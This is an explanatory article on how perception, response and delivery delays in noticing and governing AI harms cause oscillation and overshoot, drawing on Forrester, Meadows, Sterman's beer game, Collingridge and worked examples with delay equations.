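# Delays in noticing and governing AI harms

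## What are perception and response delays, and where do they arise with AI?

To keep something within bounds, a person has to notice that it has changed, decide what to do, and wait for the correction to take effect. A long wait can lead them to overcorrect. For example, in a shower with a long pipe between the mixer and the showerhead, a bather who finds the water cold turns the tap towards hot, feels no difference, and turns it further. Some seconds later the water is far too hot. The bather then turns the tap back too far for the same reason, and the water becomes too cold.

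Governments, companies and the public face a slower version of this problem with artificial intelligence. Developers deploy systems that turn out to have some harmful effects, and time passes before anyone with the power to act notices those effects, chooses a remedy and makes it work. How much harm builds up in the meantime depends on how long this takes and how fast the technology spreads.

### Where the ideas come from

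Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on control mechanisms for radar antennas and gun mounts during the Second World War and moved to MIT's new management school in 1956. There, he recalled in the 1989 talk *The beginning of system dynamics*, he met people from General Electric who could not understand why their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and then, a few years later, had to lay off half the staff. Forrester found out how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions and worked through them in a notebook with columns for inventories, employees and orders. The company's decision rules alone could make employment swing, even if incoming orders stayed constant, so the swings did not require the more obvious explanation, the business cycle. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester’s Shock to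 the System* connects this to his wartime engineering through the example of a thermostat that gets its readings late and keeps heating a building that is already warm enough. Forrester's notebook work grew into system dynamics, the study of how feedback inside a system makes it change over time.

Donella Meadows learned modelling from Forrester and co-wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model to study how a growing population and economy would meet the planet's limits. The terms "perception delay" and "response delay" come from her textbook *Thinking in Systems*.

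David Collingridge approached the subject through the politics of technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes him as a British historian of science. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he was interested in how people whom decision-makers usually leave out could shape the direction of innovation. Most writers now cite him for the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown but hard to change once they are known.

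### Stocks, loops, oscillation and overshoot

A stock is a quantity that accumulates or drains over time, such as cars on a lot, a pollutant in the sea or AI systems in use. As MIT's *Road Maps Glossary* points out, only flows in and out can change it. Its current level therefore depends on past flows. Stopping the inflow does not remove what has already come in, so a ban on new sales of a product leaves the units already sold in place.

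A balancing loop is a chain of cause and effect that pushes a quantity back towards a goal or limit. For example, a thermostat set at 18°C turns the furnace on when the room gets colder than that and off when the room has warmed up again. A reinforcing loop is a chain in which growth causes more growth, as when births enlarge a population, which then has more births. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage grows exponentially. Its doubling time is roughly 0.7 divided by the growth rate, so something that grows by 10 percent a year doubles in about seven years.

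The AI industry plausibly contains a reinforcing loop in which customers bring revenue, revenue pays for better systems, and better systems bring more customers. Regulation, lawsuits, bad publicity and a developer's own safety staff can all act as balancing loops. But as Meadows explains in *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, a chapter of her textbook, the information in a feedback loop can affect only future behaviour, because it arrives too late to change the behaviour that produced it.

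Oscillation means repeated swings above and below a target because corrections arrive late, as when someone adjusts a shower that is slow to change temperature. Overshoot means passing a limit because the signal to stop, or the stopping itself, came late, as when a driver brakes too late on ice and slides through a junction. In *A Synopsis* of their thirty-year update to *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows trace every overshoot to three causes: rapid change, a limit that is unsafe to pass, and a delay or mistake in perceiving the limit or responding to it. The difference matters for AI because a regulator that oscillates gets further chances to find the right setting, while a single overshoot can do lasting damage.

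### The three delays

Meadows introduced her three delays with a car dealer whose inventory swings up and down after one modest rise in sales. Carried over from car lots to public harms, they are:

- perception delay, the time from the start of a harm or change until those who could act recognise it;
- response delay, the time from recognising a problem to deciding what to do about it;
- delivery delay, the time from a decision to its effect, including phase-in and enforcement.

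The literature uses these terms more loosely. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* uses "response delay" for the long pipe in the shower, but by the definitions above the pipe causes a delivery delay, since the bather has already decided and turned the tap. The dealer's response delay also differs a little from a government's. She makes up only a third of any shortfall with each order, so her delay comes from correcting cautiously rather than from spending hours deliberating.

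Not every delay is a defect. The dealer averages five days of sales before she changes her orders, because a single good day may mean nothing. An agency that waits for a third and fourth report of a fault before acting is doing the same thing, and sometimes it will be right to wait. Meadows warned in *Why Systems Surprise Us*, another chapter of the same book, that acting too fast can amplify short-term ups and downs and create instability.

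### The path of an AI harm

The table below lists the delays in order, from a system's first use to a change in how people behave. The imaginary example extends a warehouse case from *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), in which mobile robots take over internal transport while people still do the picking and packing.

| Stage | Warehouse example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
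| Release or internal use | An operator brings in the robots | None yet |
| Effect | Workers' hours and tasks change for the worse | Perception delay starts |
| Recognition | A labour ministry learns of the change | Perception delay ends, response delay starts |
| Decision | The ministry adopts a rule on notice and retraining | Response delay ends, delivery delay starts |
| Rule in force | The rule begins to bind operators | Delivery delay continues |
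| Changed behaviour | Operators give notice and retrain people | Delivery delay ends |

Nobody is late to notice or respond between an AI system's release and its first harm, because there is no harm yet to see. This interval still matters because the number of systems in use may grow during it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects of a technology become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. A developer can also use a system internally before anyone else has it, and if harm begins then, only the developer's own staff are in a position to notice.

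The perception delay lasts until *those who could act* recognise the harm. A warehouse worker may know on the first day that the job has changed, but the ministry may not know for years because, as Liu explains, employment statistics record whether a person has a job but generally not which tasks it involves. A warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that could prompt people to prevent a worse one, can cut the perception delay to days. Harm that occurs through gradual changes in hours and wages produces no such event.

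The length of the response delay depends a great deal on who is deciding. A company can withdraw a faulty feature in an afternoon if its managers agree, whereas a legislature has to draft, negotiate and vote on a law.

Delivery can take years after a law is signed, a delay that is easy to underrate. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Under the timetable as amended in 2026, which Liu sets out, the main requirements apply from December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and from August 2028 for another. That is a delay of roughly three and a half to four years, not counting time for enforcement. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulated companies learn and reorganise, often in ways that move a risk elsewhere instead of removing it, and that a rule's most significant effects may appear long after it starts to apply. This is a theoretical argument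 about complex systems, not a measurement, but it gives a reason to measure the delay until behaviour changes rather than until the rule takes effect.

### Adding the delays up

On these definitions each delay starts where the one before it stops, so the total is a plain sum:

total delay = perception delay + response delay + delivery delay

Suppose that a harm takes six months to recognise, that a decision takes another eighteen, and that the decision needs two years to change what companies do. The total is four years. Better monitoring that halves the perception delay would save three months of it. Halving the delivery delay would save a year. (The numbers are invented; the point is that the longest delay offers the most room for improvement, and it need not be the one that gets the most attention.)

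Adding the delays together is a simplification, because they can overlap. A legislature can begin drafting before anyone has confirmed a harm, and a company can prepare for a rule before it takes effect. The delays also affect one another. For example, a ministry with poor data will probably take longer both to notice a harm and to decide what to do about it.

Meadows and colleagues list five causes of delay: inattention, faulty data, a false theory of how the system responds, deliberate efforts to mislead, and momentum that prevents a quick stop. Inattention, faulty data and deception mostly lengthen the perception delay. A false theory can cause delay later, when officials see the harm plainly but argue about what would reduce it. Momentum lengthens the delivery delay, because installed machines and signed contracts remain in place after a decision.

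Different delays need different remedies. Incident reports and access for outside researchers help people notice harms, but they do little when a government has the facts and cannot agree on a response. A trigger may help more in that case. This is a measurable condition that sets off a specific response, with both agreed in advance. Neither reporting nor triggers will supply the inspectors needed to enforce a new rule.

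### Liu's three lags

Shaoshan Liu, who directs research on embodied AI (robots and other machines that combine AI with sensing and movement) at an institute in Shenzhen, has proposed a similar division. Liu argues that the central risk of embodied AI is "governance lag", a widening gap between how fast it is deployed and how fast public institutions can observe, interpret and respond to its effects. This is a special case of what other writers call the pacing problem, the gap between fast technical change and slow change in law and institutions. Liu argues that the lag precedes other harms and makes them worse, because it determines whether anyone can detect and reduce them before they become entrenched. Liu does not claim that the lag does more direct harm than job losses would.

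| Liu's lag | Clock starts | Clock stops | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Robots and their effects on work arrive | The effects become reliably visible | Perception delay |
| Institutional | Someone verifies a signal | A substantive response begins | Response delay |
| Distributive | Effects on pay, hours or regional jobs become measurable | Support reaches workers or regions | Delivery delay, in part |

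The observational lag closely matches the perception delay. The institutional lag matches the response delay less closely. Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme, or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count, which seems right. But a formal review opens well before a decision, and an enforceable obligation may change well after one, so the institutional lag can end earlier or later than the response delay.

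The distributive lag fits least well. It covers one kind of remedy, help for people who lose out, and it starts when their losses become measurable, not when somebody decides to compensate them. It therefore overlaps with the institutional lag, and adding Liu's three figures together would count some months twice. Liu makes a similar point, writing that the lags often run in sequence but that losses can mount even where officials observe deployment well.

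Liu's point that a short delay means little if it covers only a fraction of the cases also applies to AI in general. A sector may respond quickly to the deployments it can see while most go unreported, and an average over the visible ones would then be misleadingly short. However, the article offers little evidence about how long delays are. Liu measures none of the three lags, limits the argument to robots and their effects on work, and concedes that direct data on the deployment of general-purpose robots are thin.

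### Two questions for the evidence

How much a delay matters depends on the speed of change. Four years is a quick response to a harm that grows by 1 percent a year, but a very slow one if the harm doubles every six months. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the speed of legislation with that of AI releases. Three US federal measures that it cites took 435, 445 and 664 days from proposal to enactment, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. At that pace, a developer could release at least four new versions in the time the fastest measure took.

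The comparison is only suggestive. One of the measures set up AI training for government purchasing staff, and another named AI as a possible research topic for a hydrology fellowship. Congress was not rushing to stop a harm in these cases, and it might move faster in an emergency. But the count runs only from bill to enactment, so it leaves out the perception and delivery delays entirely. A new version number is also a poor measure of danger, because some releases change very little. Estimates of delay need similar caution. Meadows recalled in *Why Systems Surprise Us* that Forrester told his modellers to ask everyone in a system how long a construction or processing delay was, make their best guess, and multiply it by three.

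A long delay in noticing a harm is tolerable if people can still undo the harm once they see it. If a chatbot gives bad advice on tax forms, the developer can change the chatbot and most of the users can amend their forms. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, and thousands of people copy them, the developer can't take the copies back. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates Collingridge's two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects: people must know that the technology has or will have such effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. Ending the perception delay meets only the first condition.

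Delay can make a harm harder to undo. While officials study the problem, investment, habits and dependence build up around the technology and make it harder to change, a process called entrenchment. But a rule made early on a mistaken view of the harm can gather its own investment and habits and become just as hard to remove. Policymakers therefore face what is now often called the evidence dilemma, in which acting on thin evidence may fix bad rules in place and waiting for proof may allow serious harm.

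## Why do delays cause oscillation, and can reacting faster make it worse?

A balancing loop without a delay stops correcting once the quantity reaches its goal. With a delay, corrections keep arriving after that point because they are based on a gap noticed earlier. The quantity then overshoots and swings around the goal, as happened to the bather in the slow shower. These swings can fade or grow, depending on how long the delay is and how strongly the person corrects.

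### Forrester's explanation

Forrester set out the theory in his book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). *Fons et origo* (Lane, 2022) traces it from trouble at a General Electric plant in Kentucky through a 1956 memo and a 1958 article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

In one episode described in MIT Sloan Management Review, retail sales of appliances rose by 10 percent, and shops ordered more to refill their shelves. The orders took weeks to pass through the wholesalers, and the factory took time to ship. While they waited, the shops ordered more than they needed. Distributors and wholesalers did the same, and orders at the factory jumped by 51 percent. After six months all the goods had arrived, so the shops cut their orders and sent stock back. Production eventually fell to 3 percent below its starting level.

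Forrester blamed the swings on the system's delays and decision rules rather than outside shocks, because his notebook simulation had produced swings even with constant orders. A 10 percent rise in sales is also too small to explain a 51 percent jump in factory orders unless something between the shop and the factory magnifies it. He therefore suggested that General Electric remove a level of distributors or react more slowly to surges in orders.

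The book also covers a real company with fairly steady demand but extreme swings in employment, inventory and factory backlog. According to MIT's (1961) news release about the book, a computer study found that the swings came mainly from interactions among the company's own policies. Forrester's group designed new policies that cut the swings in employment and production to about a third of their former size.

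As Lane recounts, A. Battersby broadly supported the book in a 1963 review for Operational Research Quarterly, but thought that Forrester estimated his numbers in a "somewhat cavalier fashion". Battersby also found inconsistent assumptions about operating policies in the inventory case. This kind of criticism matters because showing that company policy can produce swings in a model does not prove that it caused them at a particular factory. Proving that would require knowing exactly what customers had demanded and ruling out their demand as the cause. The beer game, described below, makes this possible.

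### The car dealer, day by day

Meadows reduced the problem to a single car dealer in *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*. The dealer wants enough cars on the lot for ten days of sales. She estimates sales by averaging the past five days, and each order covers expected sales plus a third of any shortfall. The factory takes five days to deliver. On day 25 demand rises by 10 percent and stays there.

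Suppose she sells 20 cars a day and therefore keeps 200 in stock. After the rise, she sells 22 a day and will want 220 in stock.

From day 25 to day 29, the dealer sells 22 cars a day but receives only 20, because the factory is still filling orders she placed before sales rose. Her stock falls to 190. Meanwhile, her five-day sales average catches up with the new rate and her target stock rises to 220, so by the evening of day 29 she is 30 cars short. She orders 32 cars, of which 22 replace a day's sales and 10 go towards the shortfall.

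Her larger orders begin to arrive on day 30. The lot refills and passes 220 cars on day 35. She then starts ordering fewer than 22 cars a day, but the orders she placed while she was short keep arriving for another five days. The lot peaks at 248 on day 39. By then she is ordering only about 13 cars a day, and those small orders later bring the lot down past its target to 194 on day 48. One modest, permanent rise in sales has caused a series of swings, even though the dealer has done nothing foolish.

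Meadows then has the dealer try to fix the problem. The dealer can't speed up the factory, so she tries reacting faster. First she averages sales over two days instead of five. Then she goes back to the five-day average and makes up shortfalls in two days instead of three, so each order covers half of the shortfall. Finally she slows down and makes up shortfalls over six days. The table shows the result of each change for the invented figures.

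| Dealer's rule | First low | Next high | Next low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (five-day average, a third of the shortfall) | 190 | 248 | 194 |
| Two-day average | 190 | 248 | 193 |
| Half of the shortfall per order | 190 | 267 | 146 |
| A sixth of the shortfall per order | 189 | 227 | 218 |

Meadows reports a similar pattern in her own simulation. Shortening the perception delay changed little and, if anything, made the swings slightly worse. Shortening the reaction time made them much worse, while lengthening it greatly reduced them. The dealer in her simulation calls the attempt to react faster "High leverage, wrong direction" because reaction time strongly affected the swings, but she had shortened it when she should have lengthened it.

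### How much correction can a delay bear?

Meadows warns that the effect of a given delay is not a simple matter. There is a simple formula, though, for the most basic case, in which one person corrects one quantity after one fixed delay:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − T)

In this equation, x is the gap between the quantity and its target, t is time, T is the delay and k is the strength of the correction. The left-hand side is the rate at which the gap is changing. The right-hand side sets that rate in proportion to the gap as it stood T earlier, with a minus sign because the correction acts against that earlier gap. If k is 0.1 per year, each year's correction equals a tenth of the gap as it stood T earlier.

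Everything depends on the product kT. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the cases. (He measures time in units that make k equal to 1, so his delay corresponds to kT.)

- If kT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the gap shrinks smoothly to zero.
- If kT is between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the quantity swings past its target again and again, but the swings fade.
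- If kT is exactly π/2, swings of constant size are possible.
- If kT is above π/2, the swings grow.

A little algebra gives both boundaries. A gap that shrinks smoothly has the form e^(−rt), where r is its rate of decline. Substituting this into the equation gives kT = rT · e^(−rT). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, at rT = 1, so the gap can't shrink smoothly if kT is larger than 1/e.

At the other boundary, the gap follows a steady wave, and each full swing lasts exactly four times the delay. The correction is therefore strongest just as the quantity crosses its target, when no correction is needed, because it responds to the gap's peak a quarter of a swing earlier.

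Now suppose the delay is three years, which is not unusual for public policy, and a quantity has been 100 units above its target for at least that long when correction starts.

| k (per year) | kT | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Shrinks steadily: 70 after three years, 45 after six, 28 after nine |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | Falls to 70 *below* target in the sixth year, returns to 46 above in about the twelfth, and keeps fading |
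| 0.6 | 1.8 | Falls to 130 below target in the fifth year, returns to 157 above in the eleventh, and keeps growing |

In the third row, people see a problem of 100 units and remove it at 60 units a year. This wouldn't look reckless to them, and it would be fine if the effects were immediate. But they make three years of corrections before the first one shows up in the figures.

The same equation describes the dealer once her sales estimate has settled. Her k is one third per day and her T is five days, so kT is about 1.67, just over the boundary. This close to the boundary, small details, such as whether she orders in the morning or at closing time, decide whether the swings slowly grow or slowly fade. Covering half of the shortfall with each order would raise kT to 2.5, well over the boundary, and the swings would grow, while covering a sixth would lower it to 0.83 and they would fade.

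The equation also explains why her first experiment had so little effect. The averaging period affects only her target for how many cars to have. She can still walk out and count the cars she does have, so the averaging period is outside the loop that oscillates and does not enter kT. A two-day average only makes her target jump more abruptly. Other perception delays can make the swings worse. If she could learn the number of cars on her lot only from a report that came a week late, that week would add to T and the swings would be much larger. Public officials are usually in this position, because the figure that reaches them late is the size of the problem itself.

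### Acting sooner and acting harder

The Systems Thinker's *Balancing Loops with Delays* advises managers to shorten their internal delays to make a system more stable, but when Meadows's dealer shortened what Meadows calls a response delay, her system became less stable. The advice and the example are compatible because "reacting faster" can mean either acting sooner, which reduces T, or correcting more of the gap at each step, which raises k. The dealer's reaction time set the size of each correction, so cutting it from three days to two made her corrections larger but no sooner.

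For a government with a three-year delay and a k of 0.6, halving the delay lowers kT from 1.8 to 0.9, so the swings fade instead of growing. Cutting k to 0.3 instead gives the same kT, but the swings take twice as long to fade. People should therefore correct earlier rather than more gently when they can do either. When they can't shorten the delay, as the dealer couldn't, they have to correct more gently and accept a slow return to the target. With a three-year delay, the strongest correction that avoids all swings removes only about 12 percent of the observed gap per year.

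Haste can also raise k unintentionally. An official who has waited two years for a response to take effect and sees no improvement is likely to ask for a stronger one.

The equation assumes that every correction takes effect after the same delay. Most real measures work more gradually, with some firms complying at once and others years later. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) argues that a loop with spread-out delays is more stable than one with a single fixed delay of the same average length. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which many effects come early and a few come very late, swings always fade, however strong the correction. But avoiding swings entirely becomes harder, because by a condition that Haskovec cites, k times the average delay must be no more than 0.25, compared with 0.37 for a fixed delay. Phasing in a rule might therefore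 prevent runaway swings without preventing a first overcorrection.

*A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) extends the same threshold to public institutions. It proves that, in its model, a stabilising influence of strength a causes growing swings once its delay exceeds π/(2a), and its examples of such influences include legitimacy and institutional correction. But nobody has measured k for a legislature. Legislatures also seldom make small daily adjustments as the car dealer does; more often they pass one large law and then leave the subject alone for years. The equation is therefore a better guide to a regulator that revises its requirements regularly than to a parliament that acts once in a decade.

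### Forgetting what is already on the way

The dealer's rule has a flaw that Meadows does not dwell on. When the dealer decides how many cars to order, she compares the cars on her lot with her target and ignores the cars she has already ordered, so she orders for the same shortage several times. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a 1989 article in *Management Science*, tested whether real people make this mistake. It used the beer game, a board game that MIT students had made from Forrester's General Electric model.

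Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each week they fill orders from the player below them and place orders with the player above. Orders and shipments both take time to travel, so beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Each player puts a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it. Players may not discuss the game with one another, and only the retailer sees what customers want.

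Customers want four cases a week until week 5, when demand rises to eight and stays there. Sterman therefore knew that any later swings came from the players, which Forrester could not have known for a real factory.

There were large swings, with an average period of 21 weeks. Stocks ran out all along the chain, players ordered more, and then the beer arrived all at once. Customer demand had risen by four cases a week, but orders at the factory rose by 28, to a peak of 32. The average team's costs were $2,028. As a benchmark, Sterman simulated a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and only the information that the players had, and its costs were $204.

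To find out what had gone wrong, he fitted each player's decisions to a rule of this form:

order = expected demand + k · (target − stock − b · orders on the way)

The number b is the share of outstanding orders that a player takes into account, from 0 for a player who forgets each order as soon as they place it to 1 for a player who counts them all. The target includes an allowance for beer in transit. The rule explained about 71 percent of the variation in players' orders. The average b was 0.34, and only five players took account of more than two thirds of their outstanding orders. Sterman compares players who overlook their outstanding orders to a diner who is still hungry after ordering and orders another dinner each time the waiter passes until the first one arrives.

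The player at the Grizzly brewery's factory ordered about two thirds of the shortfall every week and ignored outstanding orders. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and the player ended up with a large stock of unsold beer. At the Suds brewery, the distributor's orders were even more erratic, peaking at 50. But the Suds factory player corrected only about a third of the shortfall each week and counted all outstanding orders, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

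Reacting slowly helped the car dealer only because she was not keeping track of her earlier orders. Sterman's benchmark worked best with k = 1 and b = 1, which meant correcting the *whole* shortfall every week. This was safe because it subtracted what was already on the way. If the dealer also counts the cars she has on order, she can order enough to make up her entire shortage at once. With the invented sales figures, she then orders 28 cars a day for five days and 22 a day afterwards. The lot reaches 220 cars on day 34 and stays there, with no oscillation.

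After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had demanded. Most drew a wave that peaked somewhere between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. They blamed the customers for their losses, and some refused to believe the true figures. Many thought better forecasts would have saved them, but a player who ignores outstanding orders will order too much even with a perfect forecast. A later experiment supports Sterman on this point. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual operational causes of the problem. Orders still swung more the further a player was from the customer, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

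Sterman had records of 48 games but used only 11, with 44 players, because the others contained bookkeeping errors. This probably did not inflate the result, since the discarded games tended to be more extreme. A more serious limitation is that managers with more time, better data and permission to talk to each other might behave differently. US industrial production from 1947 to 1987 shows a similar pattern, fluctuating around its trend by about 6 percent for consumer goods and 10 percent for materials. That agrees with Sterman's account but does not establish the cause.

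Sterman thought it implausible that a manager would forget the goods the firm has on order. He suggested that problems arise in real markets because outstanding orders are spread among competitors who can't see each other's plans, as when several developers each start an office building to meet the same shortage. The Systems Thinker's *The Supply/Demand See-Saw* describes a related case in medicine. When waiting times grow, doctors add capacity while patients go elsewhere. Both responses are sensible, but together they produce a surplus of appointments.

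Several bodies may be working on the same AI harm at once, including the developer, a national regulator, the courts and a foreign legislature, and each may look only at how much harm remains. A legislator who sees the harm continue during the years between a law's adoption and its start date can easily conclude that the law was too weak. The most useful lesson for public policy seems to be to list the measures already adopted, and estimate what they will do when they take effect, before adding more. Policymakers can then respond strongly without correcting for the same harm twice.

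### Harms that no later correction can undo

All of these examples involve quantities that can go up and down. If the dealer has 248 cars when she wants 220, she pays for the extra ones and orders fewer next week. Having too many cars costs her about as much as having too few, both mistakes are temporary, and the swings themselves are the main problem. Under these conditions, it makes sense to react somewhat more slowly for the sake of stability.

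The smooth correction makes much less sense if time spent above the target does permanent damage. With the same three-year delay, suppose each unit above the target causes one irreversible injury per year. The smooth correction, with k = 0.1, allows 700 injuries from the time it starts until the gap has closed. The stronger correction, with k = 0.4, allows 125 before the quantity first reaches its target. More injuries follow when the quantity swings back above the target, but these swings fade, and people who know about the delay can take steps to prevent them. If falling below the target only means that a rule is too strict for a few years, the stronger correction is clearly better. The case for it is weaker if a rule that is too strict also does lasting damage, for example by keeping a useful medical system from patients who need it.

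In the extreme case, a single crossing does all the harm, as when a developer publishes dangerous model weights and others copy them. There is no second swing to damp, and k hardly matters, because any correction that depends on first seeing the harm comes too late. The equation also leaves out growth. In the equation, the gap stays constant until someone corrects it, but a harm that spreads with a fast-growing technology gets larger during the delay and can pass a limit before the first correction arrives.

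## Why do delays and exponential growth together cause overshoot?

The car dealer faced a single jump in sales, after which demand stayed level. If a problem grows exponentially instead, it can be many times larger when a remedy takes effect than it was when people started work on the remedy.

### Speed, a limit and a delay

Overshoot requires all three of the causes that Meadows and colleagues list: rapid change, a limit that is dangerous to exceed, and a delay or mistake in responding. If there is no dangerous limit, a quantity can keep growing safely. If it approaches the limit slowly, even a slow government has time to stop it. If people could notice and act instantly, they could stop even rapid growth at the limit. Dealing with any one of the causes is therefore enough to prevent overshoot, whether by slowing the growth, raising the limit or shortening the delay.

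*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) uses driving to illustrate the link between speed and delay. A driver takes a short time to react to the road, and the car takes longer to respond to the pedals. Drivers manage because they know about these delays and keep their speed down. A blindfolded driver steering by a passenger's instructions would face a much longer delay and could drive safely only by slowing down. Driving at the usual speed would be disastrous, and so would accelerating continuously, which is the book's analogy for exponential growth.

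At a steady 100 km/h, a car travels another 28 metres for every second of delay, so doubling the delay doubles the distance. With exponential growth, each further month of delay adds more than the month before.

### The growth rule

Suppose that a quantity has a doubling time d, and that a total delay D passes between the day it reaches its limit L and the day it stops growing. If nothing slows it in the meantime, it doubles D/d times during the delay, so

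final level = L × 2^(D/d)

To finish at the limit instead of beyond it, the whole process of noticing, deciding and acting has to begin the same number of doublings earlier:

starting level = L × 2^(−D/d)

Suppose a water weed on a lake of 1,000 hectares doubles its area every year, and the fish begin to die once it covers 100 hectares. The town council takes six months to learn that the weed has reached that point, a year to agree on a plan, and another eighteen months to hire a contractor and stop the spread. In those three years the weed doubles three times, to 800 hectares. To stop it at 100 hectares, the council would have had to start this process when the weed covered 12.5 hectares.

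| Case | Doublings during the delay | Final area (hectares) | Process must start at (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year, three-year delay | 3 | 800 | 12.5 |
| Doubles every year, delay cut to 18 months | 1.5 | 283 | 35 |
| Doubles every two years, three-year delay | 1.5 | 283 | 35 |
| Doubles every twelve years, three-year delay | 0.25 | 119 | 84 |

The size of the overshoot depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time, so halving the delay helps exactly as much as doubling the doubling time. The council can choose whichever is cheaper. If a weed takes twelve years to double, the council hardly needs to do either.

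The size of the overshoot is very sensitive to errors in estimating the delay. If the council had guessed a one-year delay, it would have expected the weed to reach 200 hectares. Forrester's advice to triple any such guess would have given the correct delay of three years. Tripling the delay cubes the factor by which the weed overshoots, from 2 to 8.

It also makes timely action hard to defend. At 12.5 hectares, the weed covers just over 1 percent of the lake, and no fish have died. A councillor who asks for money at that point can show only a growth curve, and such curves sometimes flatten on their own.

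### When growth slows near the limit

The rule assumes that the quantity grows at full speed until the day it stops. Many things slow down as they near a limit, because food or space becomes scarce before it runs out. The physicist Tom Murphy modelled this in Resilience's *Discovering limits to growth* (2011) by adding a delay to the standard equation for growth that levels off:

dA/dt = A(t) · (1 − A(t − τ))

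A is the quantity as a share of its limit, t is time and τ is the delay. The first factor represents the reinforcing loop. The bracket represents the balancing loop, which slows growth as the quantity nears its limit but responds to the quantity's value a time τ earlier. Without a delay, A rises smoothly to 1 and stays there. Murphy found that longer delays made A overshoot 1 by larger fractions and then oscillate.

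The table gives the first peak for several delays, as a multiple of the limit, next to the figure from the growth rule.

| Delay, in doubling times | Peak if growth runs at full speed until it stops | Peak in Murphy's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 (no overshoot) |
| 1 | 2 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.2 |

Gradual braking greatly reduces overshoot when the delay is short. With a delay of one doubling time, the overshoot is only 7 percent instead of 100 percent. Braking helps much less when the delay is three doubling times, because the reading is then so old that growth has barely begun to slow when the quantity passes its limit. Close to the limit, the equation behaves like the simple oscillation equation, with the growth rate in place of k, so swings never die out if the delay exceeds about 2.3 doubling times. The growth rule is best treated as the worst case, which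 applies in full when there is no warning of a limit until the quantity has crossed it.

### Overshoot that settles and overshoot that does damage

What happens after the peak depends on whether the limit stays the same. Meadows and colleagues describe a population that exceeds its environment's carrying capacity, the number the environment can support indefinitely, and then dies back to it, either smoothly or in swings. In a worse case, the population uses up something it needs while it is above the limit, which lowers the limit. For example, deer or goats without natural enemies often overgraze their range, and the soil erodes.

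Suppose a pasture can feed 100 goats and the herd reaches 160. If the grass survives, the herd has to shrink by 60. If the goats strip the hillside and the remaining pasture can feed only 40, the herd has to shrink by 120, and waiting won't bring the old herd back. Murphy points out that his equation can't show this lasting damage because it always returns to the same limit.

Meadows and colleagues expected the damaging kind of overshoot to be common, since a period of overshoot generally wastes resources and lowers carrying capacity. Their example from industry was whaling, where whalers met each shortage with more power and better technology and wiped out one species after another. Their thirty-year update added the North Atlantic cod fishery, which had lasted for hundreds of years before it collapsed.

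### DDT and the harm already in the pipeline

Stopping growth does not end a harm if the substance that causes it takes years to reach its victims. *The Limits to Growth* illustrates this with a simulation of the insecticide DDT, drawn from a study by Jørgen Randers and Dennis Meadows. The world was then using about 100,000 tons of DDT a year. Some of the sprayed DDT evaporates, travels long distances in the air and falls into the sea. Plankton take it up, fish eat the plankton, and people eat some of the fish. Each step takes time, and at each step DDT can break down, return to the water or build up in living tissue.

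The simulation was based on actual world DDT use from 1940 to 1970, followed by a gradual decline to zero by 2000. The simulated amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years after use began to fall and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

Meadows and colleagues concluded that if a pollutant takes a long time to appear in a harmful form, there will be an equally long wait between controlling it and seeing the harm decline. Waiting to detect harm before imposing controls will therefore "probably guarantee that the problem will get much worse before it gets better". They thought the same held, with different numbers, for mercury, lead, radioactive waste and other long-lived poisons.

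The conclusion is sound for substances of this type, but the DDT figures overstate how much of the wait was due to natural processes. The simulated phase-out took thirty years. If use fell evenly, farmers were still spraying two thirds as much in 1980 as in 1970, so much of the DDT that kept the level in fish high had not left the factory when the phase-out began. A sudden ban would have brought the peak forward. The two waits also don't have to be equally long. The time DDT takes to travel to the fish delays the first harm and the first improvement equally, but how fast the level then falls depends on how quickly DDT breaks down or leaves the food chain.

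### Social delays and the ozone layer

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) describes "social delays" as well as physical ones, meaning the time a society needs to absorb a change or prepare for it. It argues that technology can change fast, while political and social institutions change slowly and almost never in anticipation of a need. Meanwhile, exponential growth left societies less and less time to adjust. The world's population had taken more than a hundred years to grow from one billion to two and thirty more to reach three, and the fourth billion was due in less than twenty.

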